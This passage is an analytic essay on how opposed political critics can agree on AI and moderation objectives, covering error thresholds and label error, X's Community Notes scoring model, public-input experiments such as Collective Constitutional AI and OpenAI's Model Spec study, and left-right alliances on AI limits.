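A system can draw criticism from both sides without being neutral. Suppose conservatives and liberals post equally often, and the system wrongly removes 300 harmless posts by conservatives and 30 by liberals. Both sides can cite real examples of unfair treatment, although conservatives have ten times as many. A system that removed posts at random would also anger both sides, because it would often remove harmless posts and leave harmful ones up. The number of complaints from each side depends as much on how well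 that side is organized as on how the system treats it.

Critics who reject the same system may want different replacements. The senators who ended federal parole in 1984 had not agreed on how long sentences should be, and the groups that defeated California's Proposition 25 wanted incompatible bail systems. California could keep its existing law, but a developer that drops one training objective has to choose another.

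### How much two opposed critics already agree on

People can agree on a great many decisions without agreeing on values. Let *a* be the cost of wrongly flagging a harmless post, *b* the cost of missing an abusive one, and *p* the probability that a post is abusive. Flagging the post has an expected cost of a(1 − p), and leaving it up has an expected cost of b·p. Flagging is better when b·p is larger than a(1 − p), which means when

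p > a / (a + b)

This is the juror's threshold from the conviction surveys, written with a separate weight for each kind of error instead of a ratio. Suppose the speech critic considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a miss, and the abuse critic considers a miss four times as bad as a wrongful removal. The speech critic would flag posts that score above 0.8 and the abuse critic would flag posts that score above 0.2, so they disagree only about posts in between. If 8,000 of 10,000 posts score outside that range, they agree on 80% of decisions, even though the ratios of their weights differ by a factor of 16.

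A better classifier could raise that share without changing anyone's values, since more confident scores are more likely to fall outside the band. But the 80% figure can also overstate how much the critics agree on disputed posts, because most of the 8,000 posts may be about uncontroversial topics such as recipes and football.

Label error reopens the dispute, because a classifier trained on past removals predicts removals, not abuse. If moderators removed only 50% of abusive posts and no harmless ones, a post with a 0.4 recorded probability of removal has a 0.8 probability of being abusive. The speech critic would have left that post up based on the recorded probability, but its true probability of abuse reaches the critic's threshold for removal. In general, a critic whose threshold for true abuse is *t* should flag posts whose recorded probability is above f + (d − f)·t, where d and f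 are the shares of abusive and harmless posts that moderators removed.

How much this matters depends on who believes it. Suppose that 6,000 of the 10,000 posts have recorded probabilities below 0.1, 2,000 are between 0.1 and 0.2, 1,200 are between 0.2 and 0.4, and 800 are between 0.4 and 0.5. None is above 0.5, because that would be impossible if moderators missed half of all abuse.

| Who believes that half of abusive posts are missing from the labels | Speech critic flags above | Abuse critic flags above | Decisions they agree on |
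|---|---|---|---|
| Neither critic | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8,000 |
| Both critics | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6,800 |
| Only the abuse critic | 0.8 | 0.1 | 6,000 |
| Only the speech critic | 0.4 | 0.2 | 8,800 |

The critics agree least when the one who most fears missed abuse also believes the labels omit a lot of it, which is what people tend to expect of political opponents. They agree most when the other critic holds that belief instead. Von Hirsch's views resembled those of the speech critic in the last row. He thought police caught few offenders, but he objected strongly to confining harmless people.

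If half of the abuse really is missing from the labels, better measurement would reduce the critics' agreements from 8,000 to 6,800. They would disagree more because they had more accurate information, but this would still be an improvement, at least for the abuse critic. When both critics trusted the labels, they agreed to leave up 2,000 posts that were 20 to 40% likely to be abusive, and the abuse critic would have wanted all of them removed.

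### Publishing assumptions and keeping disagreement

A developer can use a table like this without deciding which critic is right. Both critics would leave up the 6,000 lowest-scoring posts whatever they believed about detection, so the developer can leave them up too. For the other posts, it could publish both error rates under a range of assumptions, or report how large the labeling error would have to be to reverse a decision. Fogliato and colleagues did the latter for COMPAS when they calculated how many hidden reoffenders would overturn a finding of fairness.

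AI developers already publish rates of harmful answers and needless refusals, but they usually don't test how the rates would change if the graders were wrong. Publishing these figures makes it easier to see whether a critic disputes the figures or how bad each kind of error is, though it doesn't settle where the threshold should be.

Developers also lose information when they reduce several ratings to one label. Suppose half the raters object to each of two posts. Conservatives and liberals object to the first equally often, but only liberals object to the second. Both posts get the label "50%". A developer that keeps each rater's answer can see that the first post is hard to judge and the second divides raters by politics. Hiring more raters may help with the first, but the developer has to make a policy decision about the second.

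Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose something similar for the written principles that some developers train models on. They would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreement stays on record. This is more honest than presenting every principle as agreed. But a model still has to respond to users who ask about a contested subject, and refusing, presenting both sides and following the user's view will each please different people.

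### Agreement between people who usually disagree

X, formerly Twitter, has built a scoring system around cross-party agreement. In its Community Notes program, volunteers write notes to appear beneath posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. Meta uses the same approach, according to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the program in different languages. For rater *u* and note *n*, X's model predicts the rating as

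μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) describes μ as the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i_u* as how generous the rater is, and *i_n* as the helpfulness of the note itself. The two *f* terms are positions that the model infers from past ratings, and their product is large when the rater and the note are on the same side. X shows a note if *i_n* is at least 0.40 and rates it unhelpful if *i_n* is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

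Suppose every rater is at +1 or −1, all are equally generous, and *μ* is 0.2. If ninety raters at +1 call a note helpful (1) and ten at −1 call it unhelpful (0), its average rating is 0.9. To fit both groups, 0.2 + *i_n* + *f_n* must equal 1 and 0.2 + *i_n* − *f_n* must equal 0, so *f_n* is 0.5 and *i_n* is only 0.3, and X does not show the note. If 80% of the raters on each side call another note helpful, its average is lower, at 0.8, but *f_n* is 0 and *i_n* is 0.6, so X shows it.

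The real model also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for *i_n* as for *f_n*, so it tends to attribute a note's support to shared politics whenever shared politics could explain it.

*Community Notes* cites early research suggesting that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects. However, a false post can spread widely before enough people from both sides have rated a note on it.

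Agreement across camps is still a proxy label for accuracy, and it can be wrong in both directions. If one side resents an accurate note, the note stays hidden, which is a missed case. If both sides share a mistaken belief, a note repeating it can pass, which is a false record. Deadlock also benefits anyone who posts something misleading, because a post with no note looks the same as a post that needed none.

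The model also simplifies disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X places everyone on a single scale to avoid overfitting (mistaking noise in the data for a pattern) and expects to add more scales as the data grow. If two raters at opposite ends of that scale share a view on a foreign war, the model would wrongly count their agreement about a note on the war as bridging.

A developer could train a chatbot in much the same way, by rewarding answers that people on both sides rate as helpful. This would probably work well on questions with a summary that both sides can recognize as fair. When every possible answer pleases only one side, this training would not produce the neutral answer that the 2025 executive order on "woke AI" calls for.

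### Asking the public to choose the rules

Some developers have asked the public what a model should do instead of asking raters to apply rules the company wrote. In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, run with Anthropic's involvement, members of the public suggested principles for a chatbot and voted on them. The model then used the winning principles to give itself feedback during training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, reports that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes its performance as equivalent or superior, but notes that the same principles applied to everyone, including users who disagreed with them.

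The experiment is good evidence that public input doesn't have to make a model worse, but weaker evidence that opposed groups can agree, because a vote can produce a list of principles even when a large minority dislikes some of them.

*Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger comparison by OpenAI. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts whose best answer was a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time.

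If this means agreement on which of two answers was better, guessing would have scored 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from earlier data on human preferences, so it may have been partly predicting what people like instead of applying the rules. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but the gaps were mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These include some of the subjects that opposed camps argue about most.

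OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. Its staff then decided which changes to adopt, which to defer and which to set aside on principle or as impractical, and did not check the final wording with the participants. One reason to keep that control was that people who considered one prompt at a time could not see, for example, whether a permissive rule would help someone run a mass manipulation campaign. But it

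 meant that the public only advised the company and did not choose an objective.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how OpenAI's staff write these rules. It distinguishes hard rules, mostly prohibitions, which nobody using the model can override, from defaults, which users and developers can change. OpenAI also reports, as a "pleasant surprise," that real consensus is often possible once people write down the tradeoffs precisely enough. That fits the threshold example, in which two critics who say how bad they consider each kind of error find that they disagree on a fifth of the posts. But the people who reached this consensus all worked for one company and had to agree on something to release a product.

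Defaults that users can change avoid some disputes. Someone who wants a one-sided essay can ask for it, and nobody else has to read it. Such defaults don't help when the output could harm someone other than the user, as with an abusive post or instructions for a weapon.

Anthropic now trains its models on a constitution that it describes as "our vision for Claude's character". People inside and outside the company contributed to it, as did several Claude models. Sibarium's article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (2026), focused on the ethicists involved. Accurate labels will not reassure readers who distrust the people choosing the target. Asking users about their hopes does not settle what the target should be either. When Anthropic asked 81,000 users what they wanted from AI, many wanted more time for life outside work. Few people of any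 politics would object to that, but it does not help decide which requests a model should refuse.

Small groups that meet for long enough can agree on more. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus. Random selection makes this better evidence than a meeting of volunteers would be. But rules for a county's own software are easier to agree on than the political opinions of a chatbot that millions of people use.

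Some researchers hope to reach more people by having AI discuss issues on their behalf. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that each argue for one person's preferences. In a study with 746 participants, people preferred being represented by these agents to giving their views to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

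An agent instructed to be wordier or less cooperative had more influence. If one camp learns this before the other, it could shift the result without persuading anybody. Summaries have a similar weakness. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that language models underrepresent minority views when summarizing what people said, and that the order of contributions affects the summary. A developer relying on such a summary could wrongly conclude that the participants had reached a consensus.

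### Alliances between left and right

The most visible agreements between left and right on AI have come from campaigners. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists signers including Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter.

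The statement sets a limit but leaves open what a superintelligence should do once it is safe to build. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures." Even the limit would need a label, because someone would have to decide when a scientific consensus existed. They might survey researchers, but a survey could find a consensus that was mistaken or miss one that was sound. Signers who most fear a catastrophe would want a very high threshold for consensus, while people who most fear losing new medicines would want a lower one.

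A broader agreement followed in 2026. The institute invited about 90 people to New Orleans that January, including church leaders, union representatives, progressive organizers and Trump supporters, but nobody from the AI industry. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that 94% of those attending, all but about five people, approved even the least popular principle. One organizer kept hearing participants say that their other disputes would have to wait.

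The resulting document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), has 33 principles. By a generous count, five are objectives: AI should spread prosperity, solve real problems, be trustworthy, empower its users, and be loyal to clients in fields such as medicine and law. The other 28 forbid something or call for a right, a safeguard, a procedure or a legal penalty. None of the 33 defines a politically biased answer, although participants knew that people dispute what counts as one. Joe Allen, who used to report for Bannon's show, told Nguyen that he found the labels "based" and "woke" meaningless when applied to AI models.

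Limits are easier to agree on than objectives because people need only agree that one outcome is unacceptable, possibly for different reasons. A union leader and a pastor can both oppose chatbots that exploit children's emotional attachment. In the threshold example, such a chatbot would score above 0.8, where both critics would flag it. An objective also has to rank all the cases in the middle.

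A limit can run into the same trouble when it becomes law. A Florida bill would have barred children from having companion chatbot accounts without a parent's consent. That is close to the declaration's principle on protecting children, but a company can enforce the rule only if it knows which users are children. Spitfire News reports that the bill's opponents included people who object to age verification and digital IDs. Every age check will turn away some adults and let some children through, and people will disagree about which mistake is worse.

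The alliance has been hard to organize as well. Humans First held a meeting in New York in March 2026 to unite left and right against how technology companies were imposing AI on the public. A month later it became a conservative group. Its new chair, Amy Kremer, told the Washington Examiner, in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), that the joint version had been a great idea in theory, but left and right work differently and use different language. Her explanation is about organizing, so the failure does not prove that the two sides wanted different things from AI. In May more than 60 Trump supporters signed the group's letter asking the president to limit AI in another way, by having the most powerful models examined and approved before release.

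Politicians have sought similar alliances on narrower subjects. In August 2026 the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus was looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). The article also describes divisions within both parties over data centers. A progressive state senator in New York was pressing the Democratic governor to extend a one-year pause on new data centers, and activists with Tea Party roots were protesting against data centers that the Trump administration favored.

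Opposition to data centers was the clearest cross-party result of the November 2026 midterms. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups trying to influence AI policy. People may vote against a data center because they worry about electricity bills, water, jobs or human extinction, but the vote is almost purely a limit and contains no instruction for anyone training a model.

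The congressional races are harder to interpret. One network of campaign groups, funded largely by Anthropic, backed candidates of both parties who favored AI safety rules. The Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost, but Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, so party probably mattered more than AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, also say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the results. They write that some safety advocates want developers to stop advancing AI, while others want the most responsible developers to stay ahead.

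Gage points out that a tracker of campaign spending puts two different groups under the heading "pro-safety." One, which includes the Anthropic-funded network, believes advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for the companies building it. The other is made up of populists, whose backers include teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and who believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Both groups can support a law restraining the largest AI companies. But if one of those companies followed every safety rule, built a superintelligence that experts agreed was safe, and kept the profits, the safety group would have most of what it had asked for and the populists would have almost nothing.
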